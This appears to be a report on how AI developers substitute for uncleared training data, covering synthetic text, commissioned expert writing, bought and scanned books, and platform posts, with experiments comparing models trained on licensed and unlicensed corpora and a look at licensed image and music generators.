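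Filling a gap with synthetic text requires assumptions about what is missing. Cofone and colleagues discuss a hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on past applicants' CVs, most of them from men, and that learned to penalise signs that an applicant was a woman. To add synthetic CVs from successful women, Amazon would have had to decide what those CVs looked like, and it couldn't learn that from its data. Simulation is more dependable where the rules are known, as in the board game Go. A developer can therefore generate arithmetic exercises with more confidence than, say, the casual Portuguese that a strict licence filter removes.

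*ufakzeka-karar* (Teke, 2026), a small Turkish project, used only permissively licensed or purpose-written data to train a model for tasks such as sorting messages. Teke found no licensed, human-labelled Turkish collections for several tasks, including spotting spam, so he had AI models write and label most of the examples.

He later added 1,499 model-written comments to teach the model to recognise offensive posts. To check their style, he trained a simple classifier on them. It scored 92.6 percent on other model-written comments but 40.1 percent on comments from the web, where guessing would score about 50 percent. One classifier is limited evidence, but the synthetic comments were a poor substitute for what Turkish users post.

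### Paying experts to write

Commissioning means paying people to produce data that doesn't yet exist. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, explain that a buyer usually pays an expert's hourly rate plus a charge for the platform that recruits the experts and checks their work. One such platform, Mercor, began in 2023 as a recruitment company and switched to training data when AI developers asked it to find professionals.

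Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Weinberg and Hornstein report these figures from Mercor's financial documents in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About two-thirds of the company's revenue goes to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting. That would be about $410 million in six months.

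Figures for the whole industry are much less certain. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies spent more than $10 billion on such data in 2025, mostly from about five companies. That is about a hundred times what News Corp could earn in a year from its deals with OpenAI and Meta. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

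凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report on people hired to train AI, follows a former freelance journalist called Katya (a pseudonym). She had moved into content marketing, but AI automated much of that work. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up led her to Mercor, where she joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed checklists for grading other answers. Nobody told her who the client was. The project paused after two days and was then cancelled. Her next job was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

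Writers of commissioned data are often professionals who know their subject, but they write to a client's instructions rather than for their own readers. Their checklists also define what counts as a good answer, so a fairly small group of workers and managers can have a large effect on how a chatbot writes. Commissioned work adds little everyday conversation or argument unless the client asks for it.

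Paid writers can't write enough to replace a pretraining corpus. If writers earn $45 an hour and finish 500 words an hour, and two-thirds of the buyer's money reaches them, $10 billion buys about 74 billion words, or 0.7 percent of a ten-trillion-word corpus. Developers use commissioned work mostly after pretraining, when much less data can teach a model to follow instructions or do a particular job.

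A commissioned writer can transfer the copyright to the client by contract, so the developer needs nobody else's permission if the writer's work is original. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a practice similar to interpolation in music. A developer that can't license a company's internal reports can pay experts in the same field to write new ones. The developer is in a stronger legal position than a producer who interpolates a song, because copyright doesn't protect the professional methods the expert uses. But the developer doesn't get the real reports, which record what people did under time pressure and with incomplete information.

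An expert may still owe a former employer confidentiality, and a contractor may copy from a protected source or ask a chatbot to do the work. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) relays claims that some Chinese suppliers pay experts to endorse synthetic data. If that is true, the buyer again has to ask which texts the generator was trained on and whether the generator's terms allow this use.

### Buying books and scanning them

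By 2024 Anthropic had more than seven million pirated books and was becoming nervous about training on them. That February it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business trouble as possible. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences in the spring but let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, because another large technology company soon reached one with a publisher.

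Turvey's team instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw away the paper. Software then turned the images into text. Anthropic also built a catalogue, which its engineers used to choose books for training.

Anthropic called this Project Panama. Saueurs (2026) writes in *Project Panama* that the company wanted Claude to learn to write well instead of copying "low quality internet speak". It also worried about model collapse, in which models deteriorate by training on text that other models wrote. Books that predate chatbots avoid this problem. Anthropic was paying for human prose while other developers were using models to rewrite the web.

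Anthropic asked for a contractor that could scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months. Two million books of 80,000 words each would contain 160 billion words, or 1.6 percent of a ten-trillion-word corpus. That is about seven times the text that 50 publishers would supply in the earlier licensed-news calculation. Anthropic used only a fraction of its scanned books in each of the two training mixes that Alsup described, and it withdrew from the case a spreadsheet of what its mixes contained. Its purchases therefore don't show how much of its training text came from books.

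Second-hand books could supply the mid-twentieth-century commercial fiction that is scarce in openly licensed text. Publishers chose their authors, and editors corrected their prose. Buying second-hand probably favours titles with large print runs in languages with a busy used-book trade, and it leaves out authors who publish only online or as e-books.

Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year, according to the Washington Post article excerpted in Price (2026), *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. Based on those round figures, each book probably cost between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. HarperCollins charged $5,000 per title for a licence and gave half to the author, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Willison (2025) points out that an author earns nothing when someone buys a used copy.

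A hip-hop producer who bought a Funkadelic record owned the disc but still needed permission to sample it or replay the song. Alsup let Anthropic digitize the printed books it had bought because each digital copy replaced a printed one, took up less space and was easier to search. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the ruling, also stresses that Anthropic did not distribute new copies. Alsup's reasoning, together with his finding that training was fair use, lets a developer keep every word of a purchased book without permission, which neither interpolation nor rewriting allows.

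The method carries more legal risk elsewhere. In the European Union, the publisher of a purchased book can still opt out of commercial text mining. In India, where no court has ruled on AI training and there is no general fair-use test, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to assume they need a licence.

### Using what users have posted

Some developers hold a large supply of text, pictures and video because they run the services where people post them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit data exchange, in which the user gets a free or subsidised service and the terms of service give the company rights over what the user provides. In 2025, for example, Meta began training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union, and gave them a form for objecting. A company without its own leading model can instead sell access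 to its users' posts, as Reddit does.

User posts contain much of what is lost from openly licensed collections, including casual conversation, hobbies, local slang and smaller languages. They over-represent people who post often and leave out those who avoid the platform or object to training. The company that owns the platform pays little extra for the data, although building and running a platform costs far more than any licence in the public record. Users rarely receive a share of the money. In 17 of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, it went only to intermediaries such as platforms and publishers.

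In hip-hop, the closest parallel to a platform using its own data is groups sampling their own earlier records, but those groups had made the music, while a platform's users wrote its posts. Users do give permission, by accepting terms that many never read, but it covers only what they own. Someone who pastes a newspaper article into a post can't license it on the newspaper's behalf, so a developer that trains on the post has the same problem as one that trusts a false Creative Commons label. Terms of service may also fail to satisfy privacy law, which is separate from copyright.

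Records of what people do inside an app are now valuable too. 虎嗅 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. When the founder of a profitable AI app asked a friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek where models were heading, the friend told him to stop making products and sell his data. His users may have agreed to let the app process their data without expecting another company to train on it.

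### Which developers can afford each substitute

The prices differ so much that rough assumptions are enough to compare them. The table below assumes 80,000 words a book, $15 to buy and scan each copy, 500 words an hour for commissioned writing, and three words for every four tokens. The price of rewriting covers only computing. The table omits platform data because nobody has published a per-word price for it.

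| Source of a million words | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten as in FinePhrase | $0.12 |
| Bought and scanned books | $190 |
| Books licensed at $5,000 a title | $62,500 |
| Text commissioned at $45 an hour plus the platform's share | $135,000 |

Almost any developer, including a university group, can afford to rewrite text if it has suitable source text. Large-scale scanning costs tens of millions of dollars and requires a steady supply of cheap books, so it suits well-funded companies working in widely published languages. A smaller American developer could still scan a few thousand specialist books.

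A handful of leading developers buy the most commissioned work. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that open-model developers, application companies and large corporations are now customers too. A company adapting an existing open model to one job needs far less commissioned data than one training a general chatbot, so this market could widen even if few companies can commission the largest projects.

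Platform data is the hardest for outsiders to obtain, because the owner can refuse to sell it or can sell it only to chosen partners. A new developer can't quickly replace years of public conversation. It can build an app and use data from its own users to improve it, but the app must first be useful enough to attract them.

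## Experiments that train models with and without uncleared material

Clearance rules change a corpus, but a model trained on the changed corpus may be just as capable. Researchers check this by training models that differ only in their data and giving them the same tests.

Most of these tests are multiple-choice. MMLU has exam questions from dozens of school and professional subjects, and ARC has school science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short passage, PIQA covers how to do everyday physical tasks, and CommonSenseQA covers ordinary life. A model that guesses scores about 25 percent on MMLU, which has four answer choices per question, and 20 percent on CommonSenseQA, which has five.

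A clearance rule can weaken a model by leaving less text, by changing the mix of sources, or by removing particular works whose contents appear nowhere else. These effects need different experiments, though people often treat them as one. Researchers can test the effect of the amount of text by deleting part of a corpus at random, and the effect of the mix by keeping the amount fixed and changing each source's share. The loss of particular works shows up only in questions about their contents. In most published comparisons, every model trains on the same number of tokens, so a model with a small corpus sees the same text more often.

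### Training on openly licensed text alone

Kandpal and colleagues compared the Comma dataset, a filtered and reweighted version of their Common Pile, with six other corpora. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each corpus, using the same architecture, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and training settings. Common Corpus, KL3M and the smaller Open License Corpus were meant to contain only open text. FineWeb, the lightly filtered web corpus OSCAR, and the Pile, an older mix of 22 sources, were uncleared.

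The model trained on the Comma dataset beat the models trained on the three rival open datasets on every test. FineWeb's model was best on most tests, but Comma's was best on MMLU and ARC, possibly because the Common Pile has so much scientific writing. Comma's model did significantly worse than the models trained on the three uncleared corpora on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonSenseQA. The comparison slightly understates the Comma dataset's value, because much of the dataset is computer code and none of these tests involve programming.

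Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared these with released models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text, including Meta's first two Llama models. The one-trillion-token Comma model outperformed the comparison models on more than half the tests and scored much higher on programming, but was behind on HellaSwag and PIQA. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2.

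These larger comparisons are weaker evidence about licensing because the competing models also had different tokenizers and training settings. They date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since improved how they filter and mix data. The results show that developers can build a respectable model from open text alone, but not how good the same model would have been with uncleared text added.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) removed more of the differences in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models on nine corpora with the same architecture, tokenizer and settings, at four sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion weights. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 11 tests. Six of the corpora have mixed or unspecified licences. The first version of the project included only one permissively licensed corpus, the English part of Common Corpus. The revised version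 added the Comma dataset and MixtureVitae, the mostly permissive mix with a lot of instruction-like text.

At every size, the Common Corpus and Comma models scored lower than the models trained on each of the six mixed-licence corpora. At 1.7 billion weights, the mixed-licence averages ranged from 0.54 for the Pile to 0.64 for Nemotron-CC-HQ, a heavily refined version of Common Crawl. The table compares the scores for the three permissive corpora with those for FineWeb-Edu, the educational web corpus.

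| Test | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Comma | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| CommonSenseQA | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ARC, easy | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| HellaSwag | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| PIQA | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
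| COPA (causes and effects) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The Comma dataset did better than the Pile on most tests in Kandpal's experiment, but the Pile scored higher in Nezhurina's, 0.54 to 0.50. The teams used different tests and trained for different lengths of time. Nezhurina's team also chose its settings by experimenting with C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which may have put the Comma dataset at a disadvantage. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results, so it remains unclear whether the Comma dataset is better than the Pile, an uncleared corpus. Both teams found that the Comma dataset did worse than the best filtered web text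 on most tests.

### Why MixtureVitae came close

Models trained on MixtureVitae, a permissive corpus, scored within 0.01 of models trained on FineWeb-Edu on average across eleven tests, mostly because they led by 0.28 on CommonSenseQA and by 0.13 on MMLU. On the other nine tests, the MixtureVitae models averaged 0.59 and the FineWeb-Edu models 0.64, and the MixtureVitae models led only on BoolQ.

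FineWeb-Edu's scores on the two deciding tests are barely better than guessing. A model this small may know some of the answers and still fail to pick the right option, because it has seen few multiple-choice questions. MixtureVitae contains many instructions and worked problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues think these explain its lead. Nemotron-CC-HQ also contains a lot of this material and did well on MMLU, despite its mixed licensing. The advantage therefore probably comes from the type of text rather than its legal status, and a developer could add similar material to a cleared or an uncleared corpus.

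MixtureVitae's rank also depends on which tests are in the average. Without CommonSenseQA, it falls from fourth to seventh of the nine corpora. Comma and Common Corpus stay eighth and ninth whichever test is left out. The three corpora in the middle are too close to rank reliably.

MixtureVitae is not a strict test of clearance either, because it includes some material that its makers judged to be low-risk and a large amount of synthetic text. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text from the Common Pile because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

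### Removing the sites that opted out

Fan and colleagues tested the milder opt-out rule. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb-Edu as published and one from the version without sites that refuse AI crawlers. They then trained a third model to simulate a refusal by the whole news industry, after removing another 1,158 news publishers' sites, which held about 4 percent of the remaining tokens.

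Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5, the model without opted-out sites 42.8, and the model without news 42.6. The apparent gain from obeying the opt-outs comes from one test, WinoGrande, on which the model without opted-out sites scored 5.3 points higher for no obvious reason. Without that test, the full-corpus model leads it by 0.3 points. Differences this small are probably noise. All three corpora held far more than 100 billion tokens, so no model ran short of text. The experiment therefore tested the effects of the changed mix and the missing works, and neither noticeably affected the general test scores.

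Fan and colleagues found that, on a separate test of factual knowledge, the model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts that come from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead it. But even removing all the listed news sites did not lower scores on questions about facts that change over time or about political claims. The researchers attribute this to reprints of articles and other pages that report the same facts.

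The researchers also took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with restricted news, medical or scientific sites added in their natural proportions. Adding medical sites raised the score from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test drawn from biomedical research abstracts, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of health and science claims. Adding news or scientific sites made no consistent difference.

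The medical effect may be due to the amount of text. The restricted medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, roughly 0.2 percent of the mix when added to a corpus of 4.5 trillion. The news sites supplied only about 1 billion, or 0.02 percent, so this was a weak test of whether news matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only 100 billion training tokens in total, medical text didn't improve the biomedical score.

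### Newspapers, nonfiction and fiction in Norwegian

Protected works make up a much larger share of the available text in a small language. After Norwegian rightsholders objected to unpaid training in 2023, the government asked the country's National Library for evidence to guide a compensation scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting experiments. The library has digitised nearly every Norwegian book and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers, and the rightsholders agreed to let the study use these texts.

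The team built a base corpus of 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, code and older books and newspapers. An extended corpus of 82 billion words added 18 billion words of restricted books and 9 billion of restricted newspapers. The restricted material was about two-thirds the size of the base corpus, a share that no set of English publishers could supply.

The researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on each corpus for about 256 billion tokens, which is about three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one. They tested both models on 28 tasks, mostly in Norwegian, grouped the tasks into nine skills and added up the skill scores. The total rose from 414.0 with the base corpus to 441.8 with the extended one, an increase of 6.7 percent.

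Copyrighted books and newspapers didn't cause all of this gain. To keep the balance between languages the same, the team also added more foreign text, encyclopedia articles and code to the extended corpus. About 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words came from unrestricted sources.

To separate the effects of different kinds of writing, the team trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps on one part of the restricted material at a time. The changes below are calculated from the total scores.

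| Restricted text added | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Books and newspapers | +5.2% |
| Books originally in Norwegian | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| All books | +3.2% |
| Translated books | −1.1% |
| Fiction books | −1.4% |

De la Rosa and colleagues describe fiction as the only addition that lowered the score, but in their detailed results, adding translated books also put the score below the base model's. The models with added text all had 16 percent more training than the base model. The team didn't train the base model for the same extra time on unrestricted text, so some of the gains may come from longer training. Comparisons between the kinds of added text are more reliable, since those models all received the same extra training.

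Training on newspapers mainly improved Norwegian language skills and translation. The score for language skills, which covers commas, grammar correction and idioms, rose from 38.3 to 58.2, and the translation score rose from 41.6 to 52.9. These two increases exceed the net gain from newspapers. Scores for reading comprehension, common sense, summarising, and fairness and truthfulness all fell.

The model trained with fiction wrote the most varied and readable text in the study, by measures such as repetition and sentence length, but its scores on most other skills fell. The tests didn't cover storytelling or understanding a plot, which a model might learn best from novels. The model's low total score is therefore weak evidence about the value of fiction for creative writing.

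Starting from an existing model nearly eliminated the benefit of restricted text. When the team began with Mistral 7B, which its makers had trained mostly on English, the totals were 480.3 with the base corpus and 483.0 with the extended one, a difference of 0.6 percent. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest either that Mistral had already learned from so much text that more Norwegian added little, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar protected works. If the second explanation is right, the version trained on the base corpus wasn't free of uncleared material.

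After seeing the results, some rightsholders asked for a new reading of the agreements that had allowed the use of their newspapers. In response, the team removed about a billion words from the base corpus, trained new models and released those instead. The new models performed about as well as the ones they replaced.

### Knowledge of particular books

General tests can miss the effect of leaving a single work out of training. Researchers can look for that effect in commercial models if they know which works the developers probably used. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) studied 12,916 books, 6,349 of them in Books3, a collection of pirated books. The researchers took up to 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage, and asked six commercial or open models to fill it in. A reader who doesn't know the book usually can't name the character who "pulled his feet up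 onto the branch".

Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because popular books are more likely to be in the collection and also more widely quoted online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication years as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a book is in Books3 but should not otherwise affect the result. The pirate library behind Books3 had collected far more books from some years than from others. For each year t they calculated

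shareₜ = (Books3 titles first published in year t) / (all Books3 titles)

They used this share and the book's popularity to predict whether each book was in Books3, then measured how the models' accuracy varied with that prediction. In effect, they compared books from years that the pirates covered well with similar books from years with poor coverage.

| Model | Gain from Books3, relative to average accuracy |
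|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None detected |

The GPT models found the right name in only about 11 or 12 passages out of 100, so a gain of 21 to 23 percent means just two or three more names per 100 passages. The effect was larger for less popular books. A model can learn the characters of a bestseller from reviews and fan sites, but the text may be the only source for an obscure novel.

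The law professor Matthew Sag objects, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, that the test measures memorisation and that calling the result "LLM performance" invites courts and legislators to misuse it. Earlier researchers had used the same test to find out which books a model had memorised. He points out that filling in a name is almost no evidence of whether a model can summarise, translate or follow instructions. His criticism is fair about general ability, but a chatbot does need to remember a little-known novel to answer questions about it, which is the ability this study measures.

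The method has other weaknesses. A book's publication year may affect how much people have written about it online, and a book from 2022 may have come out after a model's training data ended. Jia and Nagaraj got the full text of every book, including those outside Books3, from another pirate library, LibGen. If developers also trained on LibGen, many of the comparison books would have been in the training data, and the estimate would be too low.

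Fan and colleagues directly tested how excluding particular works affects a model. They had an AI model write 1,000 four-option questions from *New York Times* articles and put them to their own small models. The model trained on the full corpus, including the articles, got 28.9 percent right, compared with 27.5 percent for the model trained without opted-out sites. Random guessing would average 25 percent. The 14-question gap could be chance, but the model trained without the articles also reproduced slightly less of their wording.

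### Less text or a different mix

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) measured how a licence filter affects fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular job. Li trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, to read a report of a medical trial and decide whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. The reports were free to read online, but many had licences that forbade commercial use or adaptation. Keeping only reports that were under CC BY or CC0 or in the public domain left 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles.

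With the same settings, the filtered model answered 92.9 percent of 1,218 test questions correctly and the unfiltered model 94.1 percent, a difference of 1.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.1). The filtered model made about a fifth more errors.

The filter also nearly halved the training set, so the drop could come from having fewer examples, from losing certain journals, or from both. Training a third model on 1,431 articles picked at random from the full set would show how much of the drop comes from the smaller size alone. If that model did as badly as the filtered one, the licences would matter only because they made the set smaller. The experiment can't show the effect of clearing the text used in pretraining, since Qwen3's developer has not published what that text was.

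When Nezhurina and colleagues lengthened the training run on FineWeb-Edu from 300 billion to one trillion tokens, the average score rose from 0.57 to 0.60. At 300 billion tokens, training on the Comma dataset gave a score 0.07 lower than training on FineWeb-Edu, a difference more than twice as large. The mix and quality of the text therefore probably explain more of that gap than the amount.

More text can sometimes make up for missing works. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.7 trillion tokens, without opted-out sites, and it answered 30.2 percent of the *New York Times* questions correctly. The model trained on only 100 billion tokens, including the articles, scored 28.9 percent. Adding restricted news back at the end of the longer run did not help, which is consistent with the facts being available elsewhere.

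### Which abilities suffer

School and science knowledge holds up best. Removing opted-out sites barely changes scores on the standard tests. The small Comma model led on MMLU and ARC in Kandpal's comparison, although it trailed FineWeb-Edu on ARC in Nezhurina's. Programming ability does not seem to suffer, because free software licences cover a great deal of good code. Models trained only on open text, which includes few blogs and hobby pages, do worse on everyday common sense.

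Removing over a thousand news publishers made no clear difference in English, where the same facts appear on many other sites. Adding newspapers produced one of the largest gains in Norwegian, mostly in grammar and translation rather than knowledge of the news. Newspapers can therefore matter a lot as examples of good writing in a language that has few others. None of these experiments tested whether a model knows about very recent events, for which reprints may be slower or scarcer.

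When works are missing from the training data, the clearest loss is detailed knowledge of obscure books, though the evidence comes from commercial models whose training data are not public. The evidence for medicine is weaker. It consists of one small gain that depended on how long the model had trained, and one fine-tuning result that doesn't separate the effect of the data's licence from the effect of its quantity. Fiction may matter most for storytelling, but researchers haven't measured that.

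Smaller languages probably lose the most, because a strict rule can remove a large share of the good text in the language, as the Norwegian corpus shows. Starting from a model trained on other languages nearly closed the gap for Norwegian, but a developer who wants a fully cleared model can do this only if the starting model was cleared too.

### From small models to the largest

A common estimate of pretraining compute is six arithmetic operations per weight per token. It allows a rough comparison between the experiments and Qwen3 8B, a modest commercial-grade model that Kandpal's team used as a reference point.

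| Models | Weights | Tokens read | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal's seven-corpus comparison | 1.7 billion | 28 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Fan's models trained from scratch | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Nezhurina's nine-corpus comparison | 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²¹ |
| Norwegian models trained from scratch | 7 billion | 256 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Comma, longer run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
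| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Even the Norwegian models took less than a hundredth of the computing used for Qwen3 8B, and the largest commercial models use far more. Some results should still carry over to larger models. In Nezhurina's experiments, the ranking of the six mixed-licence corpora barely changed between the smallest and largest models, and the gaps between corpora widened. Scale alone is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness of openly licensed text on everyday common sense. But MixtureVitae rose from eighth place at 0.13 billion weights to fourth at 1.7 billion, so small trials can be badly misleading about an unusual mix.

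Experiments with small models probably understate how much large models lose when particular works are removed from training. Small models can't store many rare facts, so they lose little when a source of them is removed. Jia and Nagaraj found that Books3 had no effect on the Llama model with eight billion weights but a clear effect on the 70-billion-weight version. On Fan's *New York Times* questions, the open Qwen2.5 models went from 24.4 percent right at half a billion weights to 36.4 percent at seven billion, while GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent without being shown the articles. These models may have been trained on the articles, so their scores can't show how well a large model would do without that training.

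The amount of available text also matters more in larger training runs. With the Comma mix, a run of 36 trillion tokens would repeat some sources almost 300 times, compared with 16 times in the two-trillion-token run. Earlier research suggests that heavy repetition has diminishing returns. A large developer limited to open text would have to find more of it, generate synthetic text, or train on fewer tokens than its rivals.

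Later stages of training could reduce the effect of leaving material out. When the Norwegian team fine-tuned its models on nearly 5,000 written instructions and answers, the gap between the base and extended corpora shrank from 6.7 to 2.9 percent. Commercial developers spend heavily on this kind of data, which may hide some differences in pretraining. It is less likely to supply missing details, such as the plot of an obscure novel, unless the instructions or answers include them.

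A direct test would train two large models that differ only in whether their training data includes uncleared material. Nezhurina's team used about 9,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 1.7 billion weights on one trillion tokens. At the same efficiency, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 5.9 million hours. Training both models would cost around $35 million at $3 an hour, which a leading developer could afford but the university groups that have run most of the public experiments could not.

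## How products built on licensed material behave

Several companies sell image and music generators that they say were trained on licensed or owned works. Comparing these with rival products or earlier versions shows what customers can and can't make with them. The comparisons are weaker evidence about training, because a company that signs a licence often changes its model, product rules and prices within a few months. The most useful cases are those in which a product rule changed before the model did.

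### Image generators trained on stock libraries

Adobe launched its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023 and said it had trained the first model on Adobe Stock, its marketplace for photographs and illustrations, along with openly licensed and public-domain works. Adobe relied on the terms that contributors had accepted when they uploaded their pictures, and later paid them a bonus. It promoted Firefly as safe for commercial use and offered some business customers protection against copyright claims.

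For users, Firefly's safety mostly means that it avoids famous characters, logos and named public figures. Adobe's moderators screen stock images for such things, so the model should have seen few of them, and Adobe also filters prompts. A user who types the name of a cartoon mouse and gets an ordinary mouse can't tell whether the screening or the filter was responsible. Describing the character without naming it is a better test, because a close likeness would suggest that the filter was mostly responsible.

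Some of Firefly's errors probably had nothing to do with licensing. In March 2024 the news site Semafor found that Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany and Black delegates at the American constitutional convention of 1787. Google had paused pictures of people in its Gemini chatbot a few weeks earlier over similar images, which it blamed on a poorly tuned attempt to show a range of people. Adobe and Google described very different training data, so the errors more likely came from how they adjusted their products.

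Adobe Stock began formally accepting AI-made images in late 2022, and Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that they made up about 5 percent of the images used to train Firefly, Adobe's image generator. Some came from Midjourney, a rival generator trained on web images without their owners' permission. Adobe replied that all its stock images went through moderation. Moderators can check a picture for logos or recognisable characters, but they can't tell from the picture whose work its generator was trained on. Adobe therefore had a licence from the person who uploaded each image, but not necessarily from the people whose work was used to train the generator that made it.

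In April 2025, Adobe added image models from Google, OpenAI and other companies to the Firefly app, alongside its own. A picture made in Firefly may therefore come from a model whose training data Adobe has made no promise about, so any test has to record which model the user chose.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, released an image generator with the chipmaker Nvidia in September 2023. Getty trained it on its creative library, the pictures it sells for advertising and design, and left out its news, sport and celebrity photographs. People in news photographs have usually not agreed to appear in advertisements, so Getty could not have offered their likenesses for commercial use. As a result, the generator can make a convincing picture of an office meeting but not of a particular politician. Getty had banned AI-made uploads a year earlier and does not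 add the generator's pictures to the library it sells, which should keep out AI-made images like those Bloomberg found in Firefly's training data.

### What Udio and Suno trained on before their deals

Udio and Suno turn a written request into a finished song with vocals. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in June 2024 for training on their recordings. In August 2024, Suno told the court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, apart from those behind paywalls and passwords (quoted in Stober and Dornis, 2025, *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*).

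On 20 October 2026, Suno again admitted that it took training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It argues that this was fair use. Udio has disclosed less, but Sony gained access to its training data through the lawsuit and alleges that Udio copied 30,442 of Sony's recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit*.

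These admissions describe the old models' data better than the companies have described any licensed replacement. The admissions came out because the labels sued, and a company that settles no longer has to answer the other side's questions about its data.

### Restrictions that came before the new models

Udio reached its agreement with Universal on 29 October 2025. Udio's *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership* lists the changes for subscribers. Udio disabled downloads of audio, video and stems (the separate tracks for vocals, drums and other parts). In return, it raised the monthly credits for generating songs from 1,200 to 2,400 on the Standard plan and from 4,800 to 6,000 on the Pro plan. The list does not include a new model.

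Udio and Universal had promised a platform with licensed training data for 2026. In September, Warner's chief executive was still describing Udio's launch as yet to come, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Users therefore lost the ability to download songs long before any licensed model could have affected the music. Universal favours this "walled garden", in which AI-made songs can't leave the service. Udio strengthened it in July 2026 by adding copy protection to its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

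When Suno settled with Warner in November 2025, it promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones, and the two companies said that paying users would face monthly download limits. The limits took effect on 3 September 2026, six days before the new models came out, and they apply to songs users made with the old models. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) sets them at 20 songs a month on the Pro plan and 60 on the more expensive Premier plan, with more available for a fee. Free users get seven downloads in total. Premier subscribers can still export without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software.

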